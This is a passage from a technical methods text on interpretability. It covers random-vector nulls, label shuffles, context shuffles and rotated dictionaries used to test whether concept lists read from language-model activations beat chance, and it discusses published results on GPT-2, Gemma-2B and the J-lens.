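With the J-lens, the score becomes $w_i \cdot J_\ell r$, and the covariance of all the scores is

$$\text{cov}(s) = W_U J_\ell J_\ell^\top W_U^\top$$

The derivation above carries over with J-lens vectors in place of rows. The Jacobian can change both the lengths and the angles, and its singular value decomposition shows how. If $u_k$ are the output directions and $\sigma_k$ the gains, then

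$$J_\ell r = \sum_k \sigma_k\, g_k\, u_k$$

where the $g_k$ are independent standard normal numbers. Every random vector thus comes out as a mixture of the same output directions, and only the weights are random. If one gain is far larger than the others, almost every vector comes out pointing along $u_1$ or directly away from it. A thousand random vectors then give minor variations on two lists.

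The effective number of output directions measures how serious this is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

When all gains are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of dimensions, which is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. The few directions that the Jacobian over-amplifies in that model would lower it sharply. If five directions had a gain of 10 and the rest had a gain of 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be 45. Two random vectors would then typically have a cosine of about 0.03 before the lens and 0.15 after it. If only one direction were amplified, with a gain of 50, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be 2.

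What the amplified directions stand for is hard to predict. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* says the largest gain goes to the direction with the highest product of three quantities: how strongly the final layer responds to it, how steady that response is over later token positions, and how consistent it is across texts. A document's topic stays steady across positions, while parts of speech change from word to word. Null lists from the J-lens may therefore lean towards topics, which would make them look more like concepts than null lists from the logit lens do. But the paper tested its theory only on small models of artificial sequences, and the amplified directions in GPT-2 medium tend towards grammar and punctuation. A practical way to find out what a layer amplifies is to draw a thousand random vectors for it and see which tokens repeatedly rank first.

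The gains have to come from the averaged Jacobian, since those on a single prompt can be quite different. *A Mathematical Theory* gives an example in which every prompt has the same set of sharply unequal gains, but assigned to the directions in a different random order. Averaging over many prompts then gives every direction the same gain. The paper also compared the averaged Jacobian with 768 individual Jacobians in each of four open models and found that its gains differed from theirs.

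A large gain also doesn't show how much real activations vary along a direction, as the paper demonstrates with a two-dimensional counterexample. A uniformly random vector varies equally in all directions, so a gain of 10 along one direction multiplies that direction's contribution to the output variance by 100. If real activations vary only a tenth as much along that direction as along the others, the gain only offsets the difference. The uniform null lists would then be full of words that real activations seldom produce, so beating those lists would show little.

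### Five ways to draw the vector

The remedy is to make the random vector more like a real one. The recipes below run from the least to the most strict.

| Random vector | How to draw it | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform direction | Draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution | Similar rows, long rows and the gains of the lens |
| Matched length | Rescale the uniform vector to the length of the real one | Also the size of the vector, where size matters |
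| Matched mean and covariance | Draw from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations | Also the directions in which activations usually vary |
| Difference between random activations | Subtract one randomly chosen activation from another | Also outliers, and whatever subtraction does to a vector |
| Activation from an unrelated prompt | Run the model on another text and take the same layer | Everything except the link to this particular text |

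Matching the length doesn't affect a concept list, because the lens divides it out. Length matters when the researcher adds the vector to an activation, as in the intervention tests in a later section, or measures reconstruction error.

Matching the covariance sounds laborious, because the matrix has a million entries even for GPT-2 medium, but there is a shortcut. Given $n$ real activations $h_j$ with mean $\mu$, draw independent standard normal numbers $z_j$ and compute

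$$r = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\,(h_j - \mu)$$

This vector has exactly the mean and covariance of the sample. The sample should contain more activations than the residual stream has dimensions, or $r$ will always lie in the subspace the activations span. Matching only the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate is easier but gives a weaker null. If two coordinates always move together in real activations, this null will move them in opposite directions half the time.

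The null should include the mean $\mu$ when the real vector does. An activation contains the mean, but a steering vector made by subtracting one group of activations from another does not, because the subtraction cancels it. If the null for such a steering vector included $\mu$, it would produce lists of the words that score highest when $\mu$ itself is projected onto the vocabulary.

For the J-lens, theory suggests that the covariance-matched null will be hard to beat. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations were normally distributed, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of later final-layer vectors. A covariance-matched vector put through the lens would then vary in the same way as those predictions. Its lists should resemble the model's ordinary predictions about the coming text, and would probably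 be more readable than those of a uniform direction. *A Mathematical Theory* objects that activations are far from normal, because a few coordinates take values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues estimate the resulting error and find it largest in the early layers.

The difference between two random activations keeps these outliers because it comes from real data. This method suits steering vectors and other directions obtained by subtraction, as long as the null repeats the whole procedure. If the real direction averages differences over 50 pairs of prompts, each null direction should also use 50 pairs. A stricter version keeps the real pairs but randomly chooses the order of subtraction within each, so the differences no longer consistently point the same way. With four pairs there are only 16 ways to choose the orders, so $p$ cannot fall below 1/16 = 0.0625.

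*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports both the highest- and the lowest-scoring tokens for its directions, which is reasonable because a contrast may show up more clearly at one end. Each random direction then needs both lists too. If the researcher would count the better list for a real direction, the better list should also count for a random one.

### When the null contains the concept

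A stricter null is not always a better one. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the texts used to estimate the mean and covariance contain the concept, and the concept adds the same vector $c$ to the activation each time. The mean then contains $fc$, and a real activation with the concept exceeds it by $(1-f)c$. The null vectors vary along $c$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ times its length. Measured in those standard deviations, the real activation stands out by

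$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

If the concept occurs in 1% of the texts, this is about 10. At 10% it is 3, and at 50% it is 1, so many null vectors will contain the concept as strongly as the real one. Any other variation along $c$ lowers these figures. A researcher who studies *spider* on 200 prompts about spiders and estimates the covariance from the same prompts will get null lists full of spider-related entries, and may wrongly conclude that the real lists are no better than noise. The mean and covariance should come from general text that excludes the test prompts.

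Differences between random activations can contain real concepts. If one text is about cooking and the other about contract law, the difference contains cooking, and a working lens should show it. Such a null can show that a particular contrast is special, but it is a poor test of whether the lens can read concepts at all, since a perfect lens would give readable lists for both the real and the null vectors. The same is true of activations from unrelated prompts. For these, the researcher has to score whether a list fits its text, not whether it is coherent.

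I expect most papers that make a claim about coherence will need to report both the uniform and the covariance-matched null. If a list scores higher than the uniform null but not the covariance-matched one, its words may only reflect the directions in which the model's activations usually vary. That can still be a finding about the model, but it isn't evidence about this vector in particular.

### What random controls have found

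Two groups ran random controls on GPT-2 in 2022, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) studied the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which are fixed vectors stored in its weights. The researchers sampled ten value vectors per layer, projected each onto the vocabulary, and gave the top 30 tokens for each to graduate students in language processing. The students marked every pattern shared by at least four of the tokens, taking 8.5 minutes per list on average.

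As a control, the researchers drew ten random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the real ones. They also tested the complete outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The percentages are the share of listed tokens that belonged to some pattern:

| Projected vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Block outputs, counting stop words and punctuation as a pattern | 46% | 39.4% |
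| Block outputs, not counting them | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The random vectors reach about two fifths of the value vectors' score in both models, so the 55.1% would be quite misleading without its control. The students saw no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random lists, so the only patterns they found there were names, the third category. Names fill much of that model's vocabulary, and if they made up a fifth of it, thirty random tokens would include about six. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors and 4% for random ones, and this sixfold difference is better evidence than the overall figures.

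However, the control is small. If it used ten random vectors per model rather than per layer, ten fewer names in a single list would lower WikiLM's 22.7% by more than three points. Matching the mean and standard deviation also does not reproduce the correlations between coordinates, so a covariance-matched null might have scored higher.

Without stop words and punctuation, the block outputs score below the random vectors, even though the model adds these outputs to its residual stream. A failure to beat noise should therefore be interpreted cautiously, since a sum of many readable vectors can evidently be unreadable. In a separate check on GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found almost no overlap between the top 30 tokens of value vectors and those of random vectors, so a small set of long rows probably doesn't fill every list in this model.

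The other group applied a singular value decomposition to GPT-2's attention and feed-forward weight matrices and projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, they judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors highly interpretable. They saw no semantic structure when they applied the same procedure to matrices of Gaussian noise, but they did not report how many token lists they examined.

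Different thresholds can explain much of the disagreement. For the hand-labelled directions, this group required roughly 70 to 80% of the tokens to fit one theme, while Geva and colleagues accepted four tokens out of thirty. Three related words in a top ten, as in the worked example, would fail the strict criterion but could contribute to a pattern under the lenient one. Because the thresholds differ, the percentage from one study can't be fairly compared with the null from another.

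The noise matrices were also the weakest control in the table of recipes. The singular vectors of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries are uniformly random directions, so this control accounts for the vocabulary but not for the directions that the model habitually uses. A stricter control would draw random directions from the subspace that an attention head writes to, which has only 64 dimensions in GPT-2 medium. The researchers noticed that a head's singular vectors often share a broad theme, such as law. Random mixtures of those 64 vectors might be just as interpretable, in which case the theme would be a property of the subspace rather than of the individual singular vectors. This is plausible because when two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can mix their vectors almost arbitrarily.

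Yamagiwa and colleagues use random subspaces as the reference when they compare whole subspaces. The expected overlap is also above zero here. On their scale, identical 64-dimensional subspaces score 64, and two random ones in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes using the singular vectors of feed-forward weights to find concepts, instead of training a separate model. A random-matrix test can help choose which singular vectors to read. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the distribution expected from a randomly initialised matrix. The trained matrices depart from that distribution among both the smallest and the largest singular values. The singular vectors for those values overlap considerably with the directions in which activations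 vary most. A covariance-matched null would therefore contain many of the same directions, and would be much harder for singular vectors to beat than Gaussian noise.

*DV-Lens* (2026) compares concept-mean directions with Gaussian directions in 21 models, matching each concept direction with nulls from the same model, depth and type of module. It uses two measures of how unevenly a direction affects the vocabulary: excess kurtosis and the energy in the top 1%. Both are higher on average for concept directions than for the nulls in all 21 models, and this result holds when any one model family is left out. Matching by model and depth addresses the row-length problem that makes raw kurtosis hard to interpret. But the average difference can be positive even if many individual directions don't exceed the null, and neither measure shows whether the affected tokens are related.

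Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether first rescaling the space by the covariance of the unembedding rows helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are directions, and its eigenvalues measure how much the rows vary along each. For the null, they kept the eigenvalues and replaced the eigenvectors with random ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, with five random draws, rescaling by the real covariance beat alignment without rescaling in 50.3% of cases, and rescaling by the randomised covariance did so in 51.0% ($p$ = 0.95 for the difference).

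They conclude that any benefit comes from the eigenvalues. A simpler reading is that there was no benefit, since both rates are close to 50% and the average gain in cosine was about 0.001. Either way, the result is about alignment between languages, not concept lists. The same null would also add nothing for a single list, because a vector drawn with given eigenvalues but randomly oriented eigenvectors is equally likely to point in any direction, just like a uniformly drawn one. Matching the eigenvalues matters only for a set of vectors that share random eigenvectors, such as the activations of one prompt.

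Acharya and colleagues also measured where concept directions lie relative to the unembedding's eigenvectors. On average, they had to include eigenvectors covering 93% of the variance to capture half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for a random direction. The gap was negligible or reversed in three of the 17 models. Concept directions thus tend to lie away from the directions along which unembedding rows differ most. In six of eight models, those high-variance directions carried more information about parts of speech than the low-variance ones, though the largest gap in accuracy was only about five percentage points. Uniform null lists may therefore reflect grammar more than the real lists do, and a reader who prefers words related in meaning would favour the real lists partly for that reason.

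This finding is harder to interpret because many of the concept directions were differences between the activations of paired words, and subtracting cancels whatever the two words share. The researchers recognised the problem and found the same tendency in directions from linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which involve no subtraction. Differences between randomly paired words would have tested the effect of subtraction directly. The researchers did make this comparison for the unembedding rows, using 1,000 random token pairs in each of four models. Concept pairs leaned towards the high-variance directions and random pairs slightly away from them ($p$ < 0.0001). But random tokens include fragments and rare strings, whereas the concept pairs are ordinary words, so re-pairing the concept words at random would have been fairer.

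A null for concept lists can also correct for position in the spectrum. We can write the real direction as a weighted sum of the unembedding's eigenvectors, then randomly flip the signs of the coefficients without changing their sizes. The result has the same length in the high- and low-variance directions as the original but points elsewhere. The method fails only if one or two eigenvectors make up most of the direction, because the flipped vector is then often close to the real one or its opposite.

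## Shuffling the vocabulary and the pairing of lists with contexts

A shuffle keeps every vector and score and breaks only the link between a vector and its token label or between a token list and its context. A random-direction test instead replaces the vector and keeps the vocabulary. Shuffles take almost no compute because the model doesn't have to run again. However, researchers can easily break a link that nobody doubted and mistake the result for evidence.

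### Reassigning every name

To run a full label shuffle, the researcher stores each list as row numbers instead of words, draws one random permutation of the vocabulary, and uses it to assign each row number a new word. All the lists in a run must use the same permutation, so that a row that tops fifty lists still tops fifty lists under its new word. The researcher then scores the relabeled lists and repeats the procedure with new permutations.

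Shuffling the vocabulary is a useful control only if the score is computed from the shuffled token names. Miyashita's Vocabulary Cluster Score averages cosines between unembedding rows, and a program that looks up those rows by index will return exactly the same value after the shuffle. A score that looks up each word in an outside resource will usually drop.

That drop means little, because a random direction can also produce it. If the vocabulary consisted of 100 equally large topics, the chance that at least three of ten randomly chosen words share a topic would be about 1%. Yet a random direction whose top token has twenty close neighbours typically puts about three related words in its top ten, as calculated earlier, so it would pass the shuffle test at $p$ of about 0.01. Passing a full label shuffle therefore shows only that tokens with similar vectors tend to have related names, which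 is true of the vocabulary before anyone runs a prompt. The shuffled lists are more useful as themeless material for testing readers.

### What renaming cannot change

Some of the most quoted figures about a concept dictionary stay the same under any label shuffle. Suppose that after the shuffle, token $t$ names the vector $v_{\pi(t)}$ instead of $v_t$, where $\pi$ is the permutation. Before the shuffle, the smallest squared error that a sparse decomposition of $h$ can reach with at most $k$ entries is

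$$E_k(h) = \min_{|S| \le k,\; a_t \ge 0} \Big\| h - \sum_{t \in S} a_t v_t \Big\|^2$$

and after it,

$$E_k^{\pi}(h) = \min_{|S| \le k,\; a_t \ge 0} \Big\| h - \sum_{t \in S} a_t v_{\pi(t)} \Big\|^2$$

For any token set $S$ and weights in the second formula, $\pi(S)$ has the same size and, with the same weights, gives the same sum in the first formula. Because $\pi$ is invertible, every sum in the first formula also appears in the second. Both minimums are therefore over the same sums, so $E_k^{\pi}(h) = E_k(h)$ for every $h$ and $k$.

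The share of variance explained depends only on these errors and the activations, so it also stays the same. The number of active entries doesn't change either, because it depends on how the error falls as $k$ grows. Gradient pursuit only approximates the minimum, but it selects vectors by their inner products, not their names, so it takes the same steps unless it breaks a tie by row order.

In a small example, the dictionary has five tokens in three dimensions, the activation is $h = (2.8,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)$, and the decomposition may use two entries.

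| Vector | Original name | Name after one shuffle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | cat | loan | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | dog | the | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | tax | cat | 0 |
| (0, −0.6, 0.8) | loan | dog | 0 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | the | tax | 0 |

The two chosen vectors add up to (2.8, 0.6, 0). The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and the decomposition accounts for 98% of the squared length of $h$. With the original names, the activation is two parts *cat* and one part *dog*, which seems to be about pets. After the shuffle, it is two parts *loan* and one part *the*. The error, the two active entries and the 98% are the same for all 120 ways of naming the five vectors.

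Gurnee and colleagues report that about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active in the middle layers, and that they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond a random control. They use these numbers to argue that the J-space has a limited capacity, which is fair, but neither number depends on which word labels which vector. Their formal definition of the J-space doesn't depend on the labels either. It treats two candidate spaces as close if they approximate the model's activations about equally well, even if they have no vectors in common, so the distance between a J-space and its renamed copy is zero.

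Renaming also leaves the excess kurtosis of the scores and the effective dimension of the dictionary unchanged. It does affect pass@k, because that metric depends on a particular word, and the experiment that exchanged *spider* for *ant*, because the experimenter picks the two vectors by name. Evidence about meaning has to come from measurements like these two, which depend on the names.

### Reassigning names among similar tokens

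A full shuffle also destroys superficial regularities. A list of ten common English words becomes a mixture of fragments, Korean characters and rare strings, and almost any scorer will prefer the original. A stratified shuffle prevents this by exchanging names only among tokens that are alike in ways the researcher does not want to count as meaning:

1. Estimate each token's frequency from a reference corpus and divide the vocabulary into, say, ten frequency bands.
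2. Divide it again into five bands by the length of the token's vector. For the J-lens this means the J-lens vector at the layer in question.
3. Separate the tokens by language or script, and whole words from fragments. In many vocabularies a leading space marks the start of a word.
4. Shuffle the names within each resulting cell, and score the lists as before.

With four scripts this gives 400 cells, or about 126 tokens per cell in GPT-2 on average, though the sizes will be very uneven. A token alone in its cell keeps its name. A random permutation of any number of items leaves one in place on average, so about 400 of the 50,257 tokens would keep their names if every cell had at least one token. This matters only if the tokens at the top of the lists are mostly in tiny cells, so the researcher should report what share of the *listed* tokens changed names.

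If a list beats this shuffle, its words are related by more than frequency, vector length, script and word type. But the strata must not be based on the property the claim is about. If the claim is that a direction represents French, shuffling within French keeps every list French, and the test will fail however good the direction is. Very fine strata can cause the same problem by accident, for example if most of the rare, long-vector English words in one stratum are chemical names.

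Lists from random directions can also score higher than their stratified shuffles, because many neighbouring tokens are related in meaning as well as in script. Researchers can use both baselines by comparing how far the real list scores above its stratified shuffles with how far lists from random directions score above theirs.

### The dispute over concept geometry

A published dispute about the unembedding matrix depended on what a label shuffle leaves unchanged. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and looked up their words in the model Gemma-2B. They whitened the unembedding rows by subtracting the average row and rescaling so that the rows vary equally in all directions. They then estimated one vector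 per category, which is similar to the average of the whitened rows of its words.

They made two geometric claims. The vector for a parent category is perpendicular to the step from parent to child:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

The vectors of sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a polytope, which is a polygon generalised to more dimensions.

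In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on word sets that should not have this structure. One set contained emotion words, including the opposites joy and sadness, and another contained five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated objects each. They also kept the animal categories and replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The plots showed the same right angles and polytopes every time.

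The polytope result should not be surprising, because almost any small set of categories will form a simplex in 2,048 dimensions. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane.

Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening pushes the rows towards being perpendicular to one another, and that perpendicular rows produce the claimed right angles for any made-up hierarchy. Their example has six letters as tokens, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ labelled "bleggs". As written, it represents a category by the *sum* of its tokens, and the relation between parent and child then fails because the inner product is −2 instead of 0. With averages, which Park and colleagues' scaling requires, the relation holds exactly.

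Park and colleagues give the general derivation themselves, in an appendix. Let all rows be perpendicular with squared length $d$, and let a child category hold $n$ of its parent's $N$ words. Then

$$\ell_{\text{child}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = \frac{n\,d}{n\,N} = \frac{d}{N}, \qquad \ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = \frac{N\,d}{N^2} = \frac{d}{N}$$

The inner products $\ell_{\text{child}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}}$ are equal, so $(\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = 0$. This doesn't depend on which words the categories contain. It would hold for a child category of *dog*, *sandwich* and *running* inside a parent that adds *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*.

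The first version of the paper had too few baselines to reveal this, as one of its authors conceded in the comments on an earlier post by the critics, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The revised version added a full label shuffle, which gives each word another word's row and leaves the categories as they were:

| Measurement on Gemma-2B | Original rows | Shuffled rows |
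|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto their category's vector (1 is the predicted value for members) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories such as mammal and bird | Clearly positive | Near 0 |
| Cosine between a parent and the step to its child, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, with each category estimated from its own random 70% of words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

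The paper's best evidence comes from held-out words. The researchers fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the rows, the vectors failed this test. So related words have related rows, and the results for nonsense categories cannot account for that.

The third row of the table shows that nesting alone produces the right angle. Park and colleagues address this in the fourth row, where each category draws its own 70%, so the child's words are no longer all among the parent's. Only the original rows then keep the right angle. From this, they conclude that the right angle reflects the semantic hierarchy.

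That conclusion goes too far, because the same algebra predicts how the shuffled rows fail. Estimating the parent from $0.7N$ words raises its squared length to $d/(0.7N)$, while its inner product with the child stays at $d/N$ on average. The cosine is then about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The −0.2 therefore comes from sampling noise in the parent's vector. In the original rows, the words of a category share a common component that is much larger than this noise. The test detects that component again, after the held-out words had already shown that it exists.

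A stratified shuffle would have been a better control. If we shuffle names only among the animals, "mammal" becomes an arbitrary subset of the animals with the same number of members as before. The average of such a subset is the animal average plus noise, and in 2,048 dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The right angle should therefore remain, and if it does, it doesn't distinguish mammals from a random third of the animals. This reasoning uses plain averages, and Park and colleagues' estimator is somewhat different, so someone should test this experimentally.

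The critics also overreached. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but that alone does not produce the claimed relation. If parent and child were unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child would be −0.71 rather than zero. Park and colleagues found values far from zero when they substituted a randomly chosen parent, which rules out that version of the objection. Their co-author also pointed out that the plot for joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one, sadness had a cosine of 0.22 with joy and 0.68 with the difference between them, so he did not find the right angle the critics had reported. The 0.22 is about ten times the typical size of a chance cosine in 2,048 dimensions.

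Another commenter on the post suspected that the words ChatGPT had picked as "random" might not be random enough, and drew tokens directly from Gemma's vocabulary. These still formed polytopes, but their corners lay closer to the centre than the animals' did. Someone who checks a plot only for the presence of a polytope would miss this difference, but it would have been visible in a numerical score.

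The category vectors have therefore held up better under criticism than the geometry built on them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) still repeats the stronger claim, summarising the work as showing that semantic hierarchy is encoded as orthogonality.

### Moving lists to other texts

A context shuffle keeps the words on each list fixed and tests whether the lists fit their own prompts better than randomly assigned ones. The researcher computes one list per prompt and chooses a score for how well any list fits any prompt, such as the average similarity between the listed words and the prompt's words, measured with an outside resource. The test statistic is the average score of the real pairs. To build the null distribution, the researcher repeatedly reassigns the lists to the prompts at random and recomputes the average. Five prompts allow only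 120 pairings, so $p$ cannot fall below 1/120, or about 0.008.

Lists full of words that rank high in every context gain nothing in the context shuffle, because they fit the wrong texts as well as the right one. Random directions chosen independently of the text also fail, except by chance, however coherent their lists are. The context shuffle is therefore the most informative of the three shuffles for claims about what the model is representing in a particular context.

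Copying is the main cause of false positives in this test. A list that repeats words from its prompt will fit that prompt better than other prompts, and even an untrained network may be able to produce such a list. Removing every listed token that occurs in the prompt, along with its inflected forms, handles the most obvious cases. A stricter control is to swap lists only between prompts that share most of their wording, such as "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs" and "the number of legs on the animal that makes honey". The word *legs* fits both prompts equally, so the match depends on whether a list contains *spider* or *bee*, though the word *webs* still favours *spider* for the first prompt.

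Exchanging lists between positions in the same prompt tests whether each list fits its position. If a document is about sharks throughout, a lens that correctly shows *shark* at every position will fail this test but pass one that exchanges lists between prompts. Lists exchanged between prompts should come from similar positions, because the first few tokens of a text often have unusual activations. When each prompt contributes many lists, they should move together as a block, because they are not independent.

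An alternative to shuffling is to hold the text fixed and change the task. Gurnee and colleagues put two different questions before the same passage and read the J-lens only on the passage. When they asked which word came next, neither *adjective* nor *adj* appeared in the lists, although the model correctly continued with an adjective. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. The passage's wording cannot explain the difference, since it was identical in both cases. They found the same pattern for tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, though these are chosen examples and they report no rate over a large sample.

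### How long a top token persists

Gurnee and colleagues also used a shuffle to show that the same token tends to top the J-lens lists at neighbouring positions. At each layer, they measured how often the top token at position $t$ is also the top token at position $t + \Delta$, then compared this with the same measurement on shuffled positions, as a difference in log probability. The difference is close to zero in the early layers, rises sharply about a third of the way through the model, peaks in the middle, and falls back towards zero in the last layers, where the lists switch to predicting the next token.

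The shuffle rules out one uninteresting explanation, that a few generic tokens top the lists regardless of context. If a comma ranked first at 60% of positions, two randomly chosen positions would both have it first 36% of the time, and the shuffled baseline already includes those matches.

How far the shuffle moves positions determines what else it rules out. If one document has *shark* on top at every position and another has *tax*, shuffling positions within each document leaves the match rate at 100% and the excess at zero. Shuffling across both documents lowers the match rate to about 50%, which gives an excess of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The excess therefore measures persistence over short distances when positions are shuffled within documents, and also includes the effect of each document's overall topic when they are shuffled across documents.

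Neither version tests whether the persisting token is the right word. If a label shuffle renames row 812 from *shark* to *invoice*, the row still ranks first at the same positions, so the persistence curve would look exactly the same with meaningless names. Persistence also doesn't have to come from concepts, because anything in the residual stream that changes slowly from one position to the next will keep the same row on top. The J-lens may favour such content because it averages effects over all later positions. Repeating the measurement with a randomly rotated set of J-lens vectors would show how much of the curve comes from slowly changing activations alone.

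An experiment in which the content changed at known points gives stronger evidence that persistence follows the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists made of four blocks of twenty words, each block from a different category. Words from a category entered the J-lens lists at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the switch to the next category. Slowly changing activations might explain why the words stayed, but not why words from the right category appeared each time. The result depends on which words appear in the J-lens lists, so shuffling the labels would destroy it.

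## Comparing a sparse concept dictionary with random and rotated dictionaries

A solver that can choose any 25 of 100,000 J-lens vectors will find some that fit by chance, whatever the activation contains, so the fit of a sparse decomposition needs to be tested. The test has to change the vectors, because renaming the tokens doesn't affect the fit.

### How much a random dictionary explains

Take an activation $h$ and $V$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, all scaled to length 1. The inner product of $h$ with a random vector is close to normal, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a standard normal number $z$, and that vector on its own explains a share $z^2/d$ of the squared length of $h$. The $K$ vectors with the highest inner products are those with $z$ above a cut-off $a$, which a standard normal number exceeds with probability $K/V$. If these vectors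 are nearly perpendicular to one another, their shares add up to

$$\text{share explained} \approx \frac{K\;\mathbb{E}[z^2 \mid z > a]}{d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z^2 \mid z > a] = 1 + \frac{a\,\varphi(a)}{K/V}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Averaged over many activations, each measured from their mean, this is the variance explained.

With $V$ = 100,000, $d$ = 4,096 and $K$ = 25, the cut-off is 3.48 and the average $z^2$ above it is 14.0, so the share is 25 × 14.0/4,096, or about 8.5%. Twenty-five vectors picked at random would explain 0.6%. Doubling the dictionary size raises the share only to 9.3%, while doubling $K$ raises it to 15.5%. The number of dimensions matters most when comparing models, since the same formula gives about 46% at 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small.

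The formula is too generous at that size. Vectors that all lean towards $h$ also lean towards one another, so they partly explain the same thing. If each has cosine $c$ with $h$ and they are otherwise unrelated, the best weighted sum of them explains

$$\frac{K c^2}{1 + (K-1)\,c^2}$$

This lowers the 8.5% to 7.9% and the 46% to 32%. A pursuit algorithm recovers some of that loss because it picks each new vector by how well it fits the part of the activation that the earlier ones left unexplained. The true figure for 768 dimensions is probably between a third and a half, so a result such as "25 concepts explain 40% of the activation" would mean very little in a small model.

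In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a random dictionary for another purpose. They fixed 73,728 random unit vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, and trained only the part of the system that chooses about 160 of them for each token and sets their weights. The random vectors explained 43% of the variance at layer 12 and 40% at layer 19, close to the 41% given by the corrected formula. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the trained part need not choose the vectors with the largest inner products.

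### Building the comparison

The random dictionary has to go through the same procedure as the real one:

1. Decompose the same activations, and subtract their mean in both cases or in neither.
2. Draw one random vector per token and give it the length of that token's J-lens vector. A solver that selects by inner product will favour long vectors.
3. Use the same solver, the same $K$ and the same ban on negative weights. Allowing negative weights for one dictionary is like doubling its size.
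4. Record the share explained after each added vector, and average within prompts before comparing.

Independent random vectors still differ from J-lens vectors in the angles between them. A real vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as *limit*, *Limit* and *limits*, and once the solver has chosen one, the others add almost nothing. If 100,000 vectors came in 10,000 groups of ten near-copies, the solver would effectively have 10,000 choices, and the chance share would fall from 8.5% to 5.9%. In this respect, independent vectors set the baseline too high.

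Rotating the real dictionary fixes this. The researcher draws one random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and replaces every vector $v_t$ with $Qv_t$. All lengths and all angles between entries stay the same, near-duplicates included, and so does the spectrum, meaning how unevenly the vectors spread over the dimensions. The rotation changes only where the dictionary points relative to the model. Because $Q$ preserves lengths,

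$$\Big\| h - \sum_t a_t\, Q v_t \Big\| = \Big\| Q^\top h - \sum_t a_t\, v_t \Big\|$$

so decomposing an activation with the rotated dictionary is the same as decomposing an oppositely rotated activation with the original one. In practice nobody has to rotate 100,000 vectors. It is enough to rotate the activations, all by the same $Q$, and run them through the existing code.

The rotated and independent dictionaries can give very different baselines when the real vectors occupy few dimensions. If the real vectors all lay in 100 of 4,096 dimensions, a rotated copy could explain at most 2.4% of a typical activation, however many entries the solver used. Twenty-five independent vectors would still explain 8.5%. The J-lens vectors occupy a small subspace in the early layers, so the choice of dictionary matters there.

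A rotation also removes alignments that have nothing to do with particular concepts. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a dictionary whose vectors align only broadly with the high-variance directions would easily fit them better than its rotated copy. A stricter control sorts the principal directions of the activations by variance, divides them into bands, and rotates the dictionary only within each band. Each dictionary vector then keeps its share of squared length in every band. If the original dictionary still fits the activations better than the rotated copy, the difference is more than its distribution across the bands can explain.

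Each rotation counts as one null run, so by the formula given earlier, a single rotation can't give a $p$ below 0.5. Running twenty or more rotations takes little compute if the code rotates the activations.

### How many J-lens vectors are active

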